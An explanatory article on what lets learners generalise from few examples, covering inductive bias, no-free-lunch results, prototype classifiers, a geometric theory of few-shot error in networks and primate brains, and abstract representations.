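# Representations that let learners generalise from few examples

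## What does a learner need besides the examples?

Few-shot learning is the task of learning a new category or rule from a handful of labelled examples. Usually, a model gets a few labelled examples of each of several classes that were absent from its training, then has to sort new items into those classes. Researchers call it "m-shot" when there are m examples per class. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, tested their models on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In a one-shot test of this kind, the model gets one drawing of each of five characters that were absent from its training and must pick which of the five another drawing shows.

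A network with millions of adjustable weights can fit five drawings in countless ways, most of which fail on the next drawing. Yet few-shot accuracy is now high. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.1% accuracy, averaged over eleven image collections, with one photograph per class plus the class name, and 91.4% with sixteen photographs. Most of what made these results possible was in place before the first labelled photograph was used.

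A learner also needs a suitable representation, the list of numbers by which a model encodes an input. The largest version of DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on images without labels, turns a picture into 4,096 numbers, and *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a small classifier that works from those numbers alone. Each picture is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the arrangement of the points matters to the classifier. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the importance of representation with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw computer code for the same scene. The dump contains more information, but a person would recognise the danger only from the photograph. They also measured the effect inside ResNet-50, a standard image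 network. A simple classifier got 99% of images wrong when working from the raw pixels, and the same kind of classifier got 31% wrong when working from a late layer. The network made the images easier to classify by rearranging the information in the pixels, without adding any.

Abstraction means representing what many cases share and leaving out the details of each. In the board game Othello, many different sequences of moves lead to the same board, and any question about the board, such as who has more tiles, has the same answer for all of them. A model with the right abstraction would treat those sequences alike. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on millions of games until about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. They then taught the networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board.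 On a scale where 1 means always giving the same answer for the same board, the networks scored between 0.56 and 0.70.

Finally, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through three points on a straight line, so a learner that draws the line is acting on a preference that the points did not supply.

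### Three features and two examples

A small example shows how much that preference matters. Suppose every item has three yes/no features, written as three digits, so 110 has features 1 and 2 but not 3. There are 2³ = 8 possible items. A labelling rule assigns 0 or 1 to each item, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

The learner now sees two examples, 110 and 101, both with label 1. A rule that agrees with both examples can label the six unseen items in any way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules remain. For each unseen item, such as 011, 32 of these rules assign label 1 and 32 assign label 0. A learner with no preference among the 64 rules therefore has no grounds for guessing any of the unseen labels.

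A second learner allows only the six rules in which the label copies one of the three features or its opposite. The example 110→1 leaves three: copy feature 1, copy feature 2, and take the opposite of feature 3. The example 101→1 removes the last two, since 101 lacks feature 2 and has feature 3. Only "copy feature 1" remains, so the learner can label every input it hasn't seen. If the true rule is one of the six, those labels will all be correct.

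But suppose the true rule is "features 2 and 3 differ", which fits the same two examples.

| Item | Learner's label (copies feature 1) | True label (features 2 and 3 differ) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (seen) | 1 | 1 |
| 101 (seen) | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The learner gets two of the six unseen items right, fewer than the three expected from random guessing, and nothing in the two examples indicated that it would do badly. So a bias speeds up learning but can also cause errors. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a learner with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe, and therefore to learn, a new concept that the language does not suit. In the example, a further observation such as 100→0 leaves the learner with no rule that fits.

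A bias does less damage when it is a preference instead of a prohibition. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls the first a soft bias and the second a restriction bias, and argues for soft biases. With a soft bias, the same learner would try single-feature rules first and two-feature rules only when those fail. After 100→0 it has two candidates, "feature 2 or feature 3 or both" and "features 2 and 3 differ". The example 111→0 rules out the first, so the learner reaches the true rule after four examples, while the learner with no preferences needs all eight.

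### Mitchell's argument and the no-free-lunch theorem

The even split among the 64 rules is central to an argument in Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), which defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples. If a learner allows every conceivable rule and rejects only those that disagree with its examples, then for any new item, half of the remaining rules will include it and half will exclude it. The learner therefore cannot classify anything it hasn't seen. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review, restates the result for today's neural networks, whose biases come largely from their architecture instead of from an explicit formula.

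If all 64 rules are equally likely to be true, no method of choosing among them does better on average than any other. The learner that copies feature 1 gets all six unseen items right under one of the 64 rules, five right under 6 of them, four under 15, three under 20, two under 15, one under 6 and none under the last, for an average of three. Any other learner, even one that always predicts the opposite, gets the same spread of scores, because the 64 rules include every possible labelling of the six items once. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not.

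The general statement goes back to the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert in the 1990s: averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version. Let X be the set of inputs, Y the set of labels and f the true rule, with every function from X to Y equally likely. Let L be the share of unseen inputs that a learner A mislabels after training. Then, for every A,

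$$\mathbb{E}_f[L_A(f)] = \frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

If all functions from inputs to labels are equally likely, the label of an unseen input is independent of the labels already seen. Each of the |Y| possible labels therefore has probability 1/|Y| whatever the training data were, so any learner's expected error on unseen inputs is 1 − 1/|Y|, the same as blind guessing. This error is 50% with two labels and 99.9% with a thousand.

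The result depends entirely on that assumption. Lattimore and Hutter observe that someone who held it about the colour of the sky would, after a thousand years of blue, still think green as likely as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a uniform distribution over problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has given a good reason to accept it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the assumption as a device without advocating it, and insists that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which learner to use. How well a learner does depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets.

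These positions are closer than they look, and a weaker claim holds whichever is right. For any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data, there is some situation in which it fails and another procedure succeeds. The choice of bias therefore matters, though one bias could still work well across a very wide range of situations. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) expect this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, on the ground that real data are far more regular than random data.

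### Where a bias can sit

The bias in the toy world was a list of permitted rules, but in a working system it can enter in several places, often in more than one of them at once.

- The architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Wilson describes it as an ordinary network with many connections removed and the remaining weights forced to be equal. The constraint builds in equivariance: shift the input, and the output shifts to match.
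- The training data and the mix of tasks. Snell and colleagues got better results on five-class tests by training on harder twenty-class tasks. Data do not always pass on the regularity that produced them, though. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then taught it to predict forces. The equations that best described its force predictions differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and none was Newton's law.
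- The objective, meaning the quantity that training minimises. Wilson's example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with each power of x, so that it bends only as far as the data require. The Othello networks had learned to predict the next move, and when Vafa and colleagues had one reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.
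- The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Ask for two numbers that sum to 2, start both at zero, and reduce the squared error by gradient descent. The answer is always 1 and 1, though 2 and 0 fit just as well. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise locates biases both in the functions a network can express and in the learning algorithm.
- An explicit prior, a stated belief held before any data arrive. Bensaid and colleagues treat the name of a class this way. In their model a name is worth κ extra photographs, and the estimated centre of a class is (n × the average photograph + κ × the name) / (n + κ), where n is the number of photographs. They measured κ at about 4 for CLIP, OpenAI's model that matches images with captions. With one photograph, then, the name carries four fifths of the weight, and with sixteen it carries one fifth.
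- The representation handed to a simple classifier.

The last of these can be added to the toy example by describing each item with four numbers instead of three. The fourth is 1 when features 2 and 3 differ and 0 otherwise. The single-feature learner now has eight rules to choose from, and after 110→1 and 101→1 two remain: copy feature 1, or copy feature 4. One more example, 100→0, picks out the true rule. The learner still prefers single-feature rules, but with the new description the true rule is one of them.

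### Linear probes and prototypes

Two simple classifiers do most of the measuring in this field, and both leave the representation as they find it.

To fit a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs each labelled input through it and records the representation h. The probe scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, written together as Wh + b, and training adjusts only W and b. This training problem has no misleading local optima, so the result depends little on how the probe is trained. For ImageNet, the usual large test, the probe is a single layer from the representation to 1,000 categories, as in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026). Probes on the largest DINOv3 model averaged 93.0% over twelve smaller datasets, according to the *DINOv3* report (2025).

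The choice of representation clearly affects accuracy when labels are few. In the comparison by Bensaid and colleagues, a probe that used no class names scored 62.0% on DINOv3 features with one image per class and 86.2% with sixteen, compared with 45.8% and 78.8% for CLIP. The CLIP numbers come from earlier work and the fitting recipes may differ, so the size of the gap is approximate.

Prototype learning fits no parameters to a new class's examples. Snell and colleagues average the representations of those examples to get a prototype, then assign each new item to the class with the nearest prototype. With one example per class, the prototype is that example's representation. The method assumes that each class forms a single cluster around its centre, a strong bias that helps only if the network's representations are arranged that way.

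*ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of marine molluscs, applies this procedure to five image networks. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored highest, at 83.35% with twenty images per class. The networks had already had 100 rounds of supervised training, presumably on the same classes, so the figure is a better measure of how neatly those classes cluster than of how well a network learns unfamiliar ones.

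The two classifiers are close relatives. If c is a prototype and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, then

$$-\lVert h - c\rVert^2 = -\lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,c\cdot h - \lVert c\rVert^2$$

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is chosen. The other terms form a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, so a prototype classifier is a linear classifier whose weights are computed directly from the class averages.

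### Two claims to test

A common claim about few-shot learning is that inductive biases matter: if the examples stay fixed and only the bias changes, accuracy on unseen items changes. In the toy world, this can be shown by arithmetic. For real networks, it is still unclear how large the effect is after pretraining on enormous amounts of data, and whether it comes from the bias or from something that changed along with it.

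The other claim is that human-like biases help, so that a network which judges similarity as people do will transfer better to new tasks. This does not follow from the first claim, even though people can learn a category from a single example. By Wolpert's account, a bias helps when it matches the problems at hand, and human preferences may match photographs of everyday objects much better than they match chest X-rays. A better-trained network might also both agree more with people and transfer better, without either causing the other. Testing whether agreement improves transfer requires pushing a network towards human judgements while holding the rest fixed. That push could also do harm, since a person who saw only 110 and 101 would quite likely settle on feature 1 as well, and a network trained to agree would then get four of the six remaining items wrong.

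## What geometry lets a few examples separate new concepts?

Prototype learning uses a network's representations without changing them, so its accuracy depends on how they are arranged. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) identified four measurable features of this arrangement and used them to derive a formula for the error rate.

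### A concept as a cloud of points

Suppose a network was trained without any images of the coati, a relative of the raccoon, or the numbat, a striped Australian anteater. It still maps each photograph of either animal to a point in its representation space. The points for all coati photographs form one cloud, and the points for all numbat photographs form another. These clouds may have complicated shapes, but the theory treats each one as an ellipsoid, with a centre and a radius along each of many perpendicular directions.

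With m photographs of each animal, the boundary between the classes runs halfway between the two prototypes. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) explain in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that an ellipsoid is enough to describe each cloud because the boundary depends only on the averages of the examples, not on the clouds' finer shape.

The learner misclassifies a coati when the coati's point falls nearer to the numbat prototype. According to the theory, this happens about as often as a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds a certain signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. An SNR of 0 means 50% errors, which is guessing. An SNR of 1 means 16%, 2 means 2.3% and 3 means 0.1%. For items of concept a, when the alternative is concept b, the main terms are

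$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S+B/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D\,m}+\dfrac{O_b}{m}+O_a}}$$

- S is the signal: the squared distance between the two centres, divided by the squared radius R² of cloud a. The radius is the typical distance of an item from the centre of its cloud.
- B is the bias, which compares the sizes of the clouds. It is the squared radius of b divided by that of a, minus 1, so it is zero for equal clouds and negative when a is the larger.
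- D is the dimension, roughly the number of directions in which cloud a varies substantially. If Rᵢ is the radius along direction i, then D = (ΣRᵢ²)² / ΣRᵢ⁴. A cloud that spreads equally in 50 directions has D = 50, and a long thin one has D near 1, however many numbers the network uses to encode an image.
- O is the signal-noise overlap: how much a cloud varies along the line that joins the two centres. Each cloud has its own value.

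Kishida's course paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, gives the terms that this version drops. Two of them shrink with the square of m, and the third matters only if the clouds vary along many of the same directions.

### Why more dimensions mean fewer errors

If two clouds have equal radius R, no overlap term and a signal of 0.5, their centres are about 0.7R apart, which is less than the distance from a typical coati to the centre of its own cloud. In a flat drawing, the two clouds would look heavily mixed. The formula reduces to SNR = 0.25 × √(D × m). With one example of each class, the SNR is 1.77 in 50 dimensions, with an error of about 4%, and 0.79 in 10 dimensions, with an error of about 21%.

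The difference arises because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The new coati and the single coati example each lie a distance R from the coati centre, in different directions. If those directions are perpendicular, the squared distance between the two animals is R² + R² = 2R², by Pythagoras's theorem. The squared distance from the new coati to the numbat example is 2R² plus the squared gap between the centres, or 2.5R². The correct prototype is therefore nearer, by a small but dependable margin. In a space of few dimensions, the two coatis often lie on opposite sides of their centre, which can put them farther apart than the new coati is from the numbat example.

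More examples also reduce this noise, because averaging them brings the prototype closer to the true centre. In the simple case, the error depends on the dimension D and the number of examples m only through their product, so five examples in 10 dimensions give the same 4% error as one example in 50 dimensions.

Overlap behaves differently. If the line between the centres is one of the 50 directions in which each cloud varies, O is 0.01 for both clouds.

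| Clouds (signal 0.5, equal radii) | 1 example | 5 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions, no overlap | 21% | 4% | 0% |
| 50 dimensions, no overlap | 4% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 50 dimensions, overlap 0.01 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

O for the test item's own cloud is the only term in the formula not divided by m. With unlimited examples the prototypes sit exactly on the true centres, but new coatis still scatter along the coati–numbat line, and a few land beyond the midpoint and are misclassified. A classifier that also used the shapes of the clouds could tilt its boundary to avoid many of these errors, but the prototype rule uses only the averages.

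Bias makes the error rate differ between the two classes. Suppose the squared radius of cloud b is 0.8 times that of cloud a, still with 50 dimensions, one example and no overlap. For items of a, the numerator falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the error rises to 14%. For items of b, the error falls to 0.1%. A single example from the larger cloud tends to lie far from its own centre, and therefore far from every other item, including those of its own class. The example from the smaller cloud lies closer to its centre, so some items of a are nearer to it and are misclassified as b. This effect also shrinks as the number of examples grows.

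Higher dimension helps in this formula only when the radius stays fixed, so that the same amount of variation spreads over more directions. Adding new kinds of variation would enlarge the cloud and weaken the signal. That may explain an apparent conflict with *Neural Population Geometry and Optimal Coding of Tasks with Shared Latent Structure* (2024), which concludes that the best codes compress the less informative variables when data are scarce and expand them only when data are plentiful. However, as Li and colleagues explain, a layer can keep fewer familiar classes linearly separable as the dimension of the clouds rises.

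### One thousand new classes

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet50 trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as bee and acorn. They took 1,000 categories new to the network from the larger ImageNet collection, with 500 images of each. They froze the network, represented each image by the 2,048 numbers in its final hidden layer, and applied the prototype rule to every pair of new categories.

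Average accuracy was 98.6% with five examples of each category and 92.0% with one. Guessing would give 50%, and the same rule applied to raw pixels or to an untrained ResNet50 scored roughly 50 to 65%. The untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, so the architecture alone did not produce the useful geometry. What the network learned about 1,000 categories carried over to new ones, where accuracy was only slightly lower than on the original categories.

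The researchers then measured the four quantities for each pair and put them into the formula. Its predictions closely matched the errors, even though real clouds are surely not ellipsoids. Compared with raw pixels, the final layer gave almost all categories higher signal, higher dimension and lower overlap. Dimension rose steeply and overlap fell in the early layers, while signal rose sharply in the last few, where dimension fell somewhat.

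The predicted lopsidedness was extreme for some pairs. With one example each of the prairie gentian and the plumbago, two flowering plants, the learner recognised 87% of the gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

The formula also helps explain the surprising result that a new category's name can serve as a slightly better prototype than one photograph. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from which words appear near each other in text, and learned one rotation, shift and rescaling that matched them to the 1,000 familiar image categories. They then used the mapped name of each new category as its prototype, with no photographs, and reached 93.4%, slightly above the score from one photograph. The name-based prototypes lay further from the true centres than single photographs did. But the clouds varied less along the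 line between two name-based prototypes, and this drop in noise outweighed the loss of signal.

### Monkeys, people and networks

The same analysis works on recordings of brain activity. Sorscher and colleagues used existing recordings from macaques that had viewed 64 computer-generated objects on natural backgrounds. The recordings covered 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage that represents objects. They then simulated a learner that used this activity as its representation. Five-example accuracy was barely above chance for a simulated early stage of the visual system, 69% for V4 and 84% for IT. On the same images, ResNet50 scored 93% and AlexNet, an older network, 80%. The formula predicted the errors in IT well.

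A sample of 168 sites may be enough, even though IT has far more neurons. Sorscher and colleagues show that sampling M neurons divides the SNR by √(1 + D/M), where D is the dimension of the clouds. They estimated D at about 12 in IT, so using 168 sites lowers the SNR by about 3%.

The monkeys and the networks reached similar accuracy with different geometry. In the networks, dimension expanded through the early layers, peaked around the layer that best predicts activity in V4, and then shrank. In the macaques, dimension shrank on the way to V4 and grew again on the way to IT. V4 made up for its low dimension and high overlap with a stronger signal. So a network can predict the activity of a primate's neurons fairly well without arranging concepts as the primate brain does.

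People show a similar contrast. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the formula to brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The formula accurately predicted five-example errors for pairs of broad categories such as food and sport. Accuracy rose across visual cortex because the centres of the clouds moved further apart, whereas it rose in the early and middle layers of networks because dimension increased. In both cortex and networks, signal and dimension traded off, with higher-signal regions or layers tending to have a lower dimension. Much of the brain analysis used activity predicted by a network trained on the scans. This activity is less noisy than the scans and had a much higher SNR, so the comparison across regions partly reflects that network.

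### Averages or remembered cases?

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people store an average of a category (a prototype) or the individual cases they have met (exemplars). Laboratory experiments with artificial items tended to favour exemplars. Sorscher and colleagues found that prototypes do better for natural images and few examples.

They modelled exemplar learning by giving a new item the label of its single nearest stored example. They cut the ResNet50 clouds down to their D main directions of variation and varied the number of examples. Exemplars overtook prototypes only after about e^(D/10) examples per class, or about 7 for 20 directions and 55 for 40. In many dimensions, stored examples are all nearly the same distance from a new item, so the nearest one carries little information, while averaging the examples into a prototype cancels much of the noise. Laboratory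 items typically varied along a few chosen features and participants saw many of them, conditions that suit exemplars.

A more flexible linear classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples, did about as well as prototypes with up to roughly eight examples and better with more. A strong bias helps when examples are scarce, as in the toy example of three yes/no features, but it limits accuracy once there are enough examples to show the shape of the cloud.

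None of this establishes how people learn. Sorscher and colleagues predicted that people would make the same lopsided errors on pairs such as gentian and plumbago, and they proposed experiments to test this but did not run them.

### Language models and self-supervised training

Researchers have since applied the formula to more than photographs of objects. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to concept categories in the layers of LLaMa-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and checks that it also works for an OpenAI text-embedding model. The geometry changes from layer to layer in ways not seen in the vision networks. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) reports that the formula also predicted errors on unseen relational rules in four kinds of network.

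Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, reach a related conclusion without assuming bell curves or ellipsoids. They prove an upper bound on the error of a prototype classifier. Let V be the variance of a class along the line between two class centres, divided by the squared distance between them. For clouds of equal size, the bound for a pair of classes approaches 4V as the number of examples grows. In the worked case with overlap, V is 0.04, so the bound is 16%, while the bell-curve formula gives 0.6%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for clouds of every shape, including ones with many extreme items, and Luthra et al. prove that no constant smaller than 4 would work. Their theorem requires at least ten examples per class, so it doesn't cover one-shot or five-shot learning.

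Their experiments show how a network can have wide clouds and still classify well. They trained networks with four self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. V was between 0.5 and 2 before training and between about 0.03 and 0.13 after. The total spread of the classes, measured against the same distances, fell only modestly. Training without labels therefore tightened the clouds mainly along the lines that separate classes.

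The remaining spread can be useful for other tasks. Luthra and colleagues also trained a small network on synthetic images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. By the end of training, the directions that separated colours were nearly perpendicular to those that separated shapes. Red objects of many shapes form a wide cloud, but its width lies in directions that do not matter for telling red from blue and that a learner needs to tell squares from circles.

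### From two classes to a thousand

Nearly all of these results concern a choice between two classes. Choosing among all 1,000 new categories is much harder than an average error of 1.4% on pairs suggests, because each item has 999 wrong prototypes. If 1.4% of them lie nearer to the item than the right one, that is about 14 on average. This average is uneven, since errors are concentrated in confusable pairs and many items will have no wrong prototype nearer than the right one.

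Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, studied the many-class problem in 36 models of images, sound and text. For the largest DINOv3 model and the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, the nearest-centre rule was right 85.5% of the time. They then rotated the items of each class randomly about the class's centre. This changed only the directions in which each class varied, leaving the size of each cloud and the distances between centres the same. Accuracy rose to 100%, and similar rotations brought every model they report to at least 99.9%.

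The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes one feature of the geometry and holds the others fixed. Nearly all the errors came from clouds that stretched towards the centres of other classes. This is the signal-noise overlap again, and here it is far from random. The leopard cloud stretched towards snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, and the king crab cloud towards other crabs and plates. Each class had few serious competitors, since limiting the choice to the right class and its six strongest competitors gave an accuracy within 3 percentage points of the full thousand-way test.

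Classes can become easier to tell apart even when their clouds widen. Avidan and colleagues had Qwen3 language models predict the next content word in short children's stories from 320 candidates. As the models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 41% to 57%, although the average cloud became slightly wider. In the larger models, the variation within a class pointed less towards other classes.

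Avidan and colleagues' bell-curve theory predicted too few errors for every model, because real clouds contain more extreme items than a bell curve allows. After they corrected for this with one adjustment per model, the predictions for individual classes correlated with measured accuracy at about 0.95 in the largest DINOv3 and Qwen3 models. However, the prototypes came from hundreds or thousands of labelled items per class, so the work describes the error that remains when examples are plentiful. A learner with one or five examples would also face sampling noise.

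Locating a class's centre is more informative than treating the class as a region with an outer edge. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted each concept with a cone cut off at a minimum and a maximum distance from the origin. For visual concepts, such as images that contain a particular object, the fitted regions included about 94% of unseen examples, but also nearly as many images without the object. In most of the image models, 50% to 55% of the images inside a region were true examples, where 50% means no separation. The regions stretch to include every fitted example, even outliers, so they can overlap heavily even when a rule based on averages classifies accurately.

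### How new were the new classes?

The 1,000 test categories in the ResNet50 experiment were new to the network, but they came from the same collection of photographs as the training categories, and many were animals and plants like those in the training set. The four quantities were similar for old and new categories, as one would expect if the new categories closely resembled the old ones. On the computer-generated objects from the macaque study, five-example accuracy fell from 98.6% to 93% for ResNet50 and from 94% to 80% for AlexNet. Both the objects and the style of the pictures differed, so the drop does not isolate the effect of distribution shift, but it suggests that the geometry becomes less favourable away from the training data. The theory does not guarantee useful clouds for chest X-rays or for a rule that the network's features cannot express.

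The formula would still apply there, but someone would first have to measure the geometry it takes as given. Sorscher and colleagues used 500 labelled images per category to estimate centres, radii and overlaps. A learner with five images cannot tell from them alone whether the category forms a compact cloud or a sprawling one, and this uncertainty produces the bias term. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that people may rely instead on expectations about how much categories usually vary, drawn from the ones they already know.

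The theory also assumes that the representation stays fixed while the system learns new classes. Many practical systems adjust the whole network on the new examples, which moves the clouds, and the formula does not predict where they will end up.

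## What makes a representation abstract, and does that help?

The categories in the last section were mutually exclusive, so an animal was either a coati or a numbat. But many useful distinctions apply across categories. Apples and pears can both be ripe or unripe, and a shopper who learned to recognise ripeness in one would like to recognise it in the other. A representation can contain all the information needed to tell ripe from unripe in both fruits and still not let a learner apply what it learned from one to the other.

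Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested for abstraction in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* by fitting a linear classifier to a variable using examples from only some conditions, then measuring its accuracy in the conditions left out. They call the variable abstract in that representation if the accuracy is reliably better than it would be for conditions placed at random in the space. Ordinary decoding is easier because the classifier trains on examples from every condition and is tested only on new examples of the same conditions. This definition applies to one variable at a time. It differs from the idea of abstraction as a shorter description, which matters more for language and programs.

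### A square and a tetrahedron

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) uses the example of berries that are red or blue and round or long. Each kind of berry can be placed at the point (c, s, δ·c·s), where c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for round and −1 for long. δ sets how far the four points are from lying in a plane.

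When δ is 0, the points form a square. A learner that has seen only round berries, a red one at (1, 1, 0) and a blue one at (−1, 1, 0), puts its boundary halfway between them, where the first number is zero. Long red berries at (1, −1, 0) and long blue ones at (−1, −1, 0) fall on the correct sides of this boundary. The colour classifier also works on long berries because the line from blue to red runs in the same direction for both shapes. A shape classifier trained on one colour works on the other for the same reason.

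Now suppose that the poisonous berries are the red round ones and the blue long ones. No linear classifier can learn this from the square, because the two poisonous kinds have the same midpoint as the two safe kinds, the centre of the square. A weighted sum therefore has the same average over both pairs, so it cannot be positive for one pair and negative for the other.

When δ is 1, the points form a regular tetrahedron, with every point equally far from the other three. A linear classifier can now learn any of the 16 ways of labelling the four kinds, including the poison rule. But a colour classifier trained on round berries adds the first and third numbers, and that sum is zero for both kinds of long berry, so the classifier can't tell their colours apart.

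Between these extremes, a long berry's colour score is 1 − δ² if it is red and −(1 − δ²) if it is blue. The poison rule can use the third number, which is δ or −δ. The table assumes that individual berries scatter around these points in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction.

| δ | Colour, learned from round berries and tested on long ones | Poison rule, learned from all four kinds |
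|---|---|---|
| 0 (square) | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.75 | 91.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 (tetrahedron) | 50% | over 99.9% |

So there is a trade-off between carrying a variable over to new conditions and being able to learn arbitrary labellings, but a moderately bent square keeps most of both abilities. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that this holds for a wide range of distortions. With an undistorted layout, the share of labellings that a linear classifier can learn shrinks as the number of variables grows. Three yes/no variables give eight conditions, which can be split into equal halves in 35 ways. If the conditions sit at the corners of a cube, a linear classifier can learn only 7 of these splits.

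### Recordings from monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues looked for this geometry in two monkeys doing a task with a hidden variable, the context, which was the set of rules in force. A monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward, and correct responses to the other two only avoided a time-out. The correct responses and rewards changed for all four images at once after 50 to 70 trials, with no signal. After encountering the change on one image, the monkeys responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had evidently learned that the rules changed together.

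Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split evenly in 35 ways. One split corresponds to context, one to reward and one to the correct action, and the rest are arbitrary. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of prefrontal cortex. In the moments before the brain could respond to a new image, ordinary decoding recovered most of the 35 splits of the previous trial's conditions in every area, but very few passed the cross-condition test. Context and reward did best, passing in all three areas. Action passed in both prefrontal areas but failed in the hippocampus, even though ordinary decoding recovered it there.

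After the image appeared, one prefrontal area represented context in a geometry close to the tetrahedron, with ordinary decoding about 90% accurate and cross-condition accuracy at chance. Overall, though, the recordings looked more like the bent square. Several variables generalised across conditions at once, and ordinary decoding accuracy averaged over all 35 splits was at least 70% before the image and about 88% after it. That is higher than a perfect box with the same cross-condition accuracy would allow.

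The evidence that this geometry matters for behaviour is weaker. On trials that the monkeys got wrong, cross-condition accuracy for context was lower by a statistically significant 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding showed no significant drop, but its estimated drops were 5 to 7 points, with about three times the uncertainty, so the data do not clearly show whether the layout of the information matters or just its presence.

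Practice seems to produce the geometry. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that early in learning, prefrontal neurons that distinguished two contexts with one pair of colours tended not to do so with a second pair. By the end of learning, a context classifier trained on one pair worked on the other.

### How many tasks does it take?

Artificial networks develop the same layout when their training tasks require it. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. All 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four could be read from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two it was trained on passed the cross-condition test.

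Johnston and Fusi varied the number of tasks a network learned. Each item in their simulation was a set of five numbers. A first network scrambled these into a code with about 190 effective dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units responded to any one item. A classifier trained on this code for half of the possible items did much worse on the other half. A second network received the scrambled code and learned several yes/no tasks at once. Each task split the original five-dimensional space in two with a randomly placed flat boundary.

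With one task, the second network's final representation collapsed onto a line that held little more than the answer, and with two it kept two dimensions. Once there were more tasks than variables, the representation became abstract for all five variables. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on a new random task in half of the space was more than 90% correct in the other half. With nine, a linear formula fitted on one half also predicted a variable's value in the other half, with an r² above 0.8, even though the network had been trained only on yes/no answers.

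This happens because the output layer has to produce every answer as a weighted sum of the same representation. Ten tasks that divide the same five-dimensional space have correlated answers, which vary along roughly five directions. Training therefore strengthens about five directions that serve all the tasks.

After the network had trained on ten tasks, a classifier using its representation could learn a new task from few samples almost as well as one trained directly on the five original numbers. This was also true when the samples came from only one half of the space and the test items from the other.

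The result depends on the tasks sharing structure. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid of cells and labelled each cell at random. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not recover the five variables. A network trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still had a strongly abstract layout, so a minority of related tasks can be enough. But the new tasks in the few-sample test also had flat boundaries in the same variables, so the training tasks gave the network a bias that suited the test, as in the favourable case of the toy world with three features.

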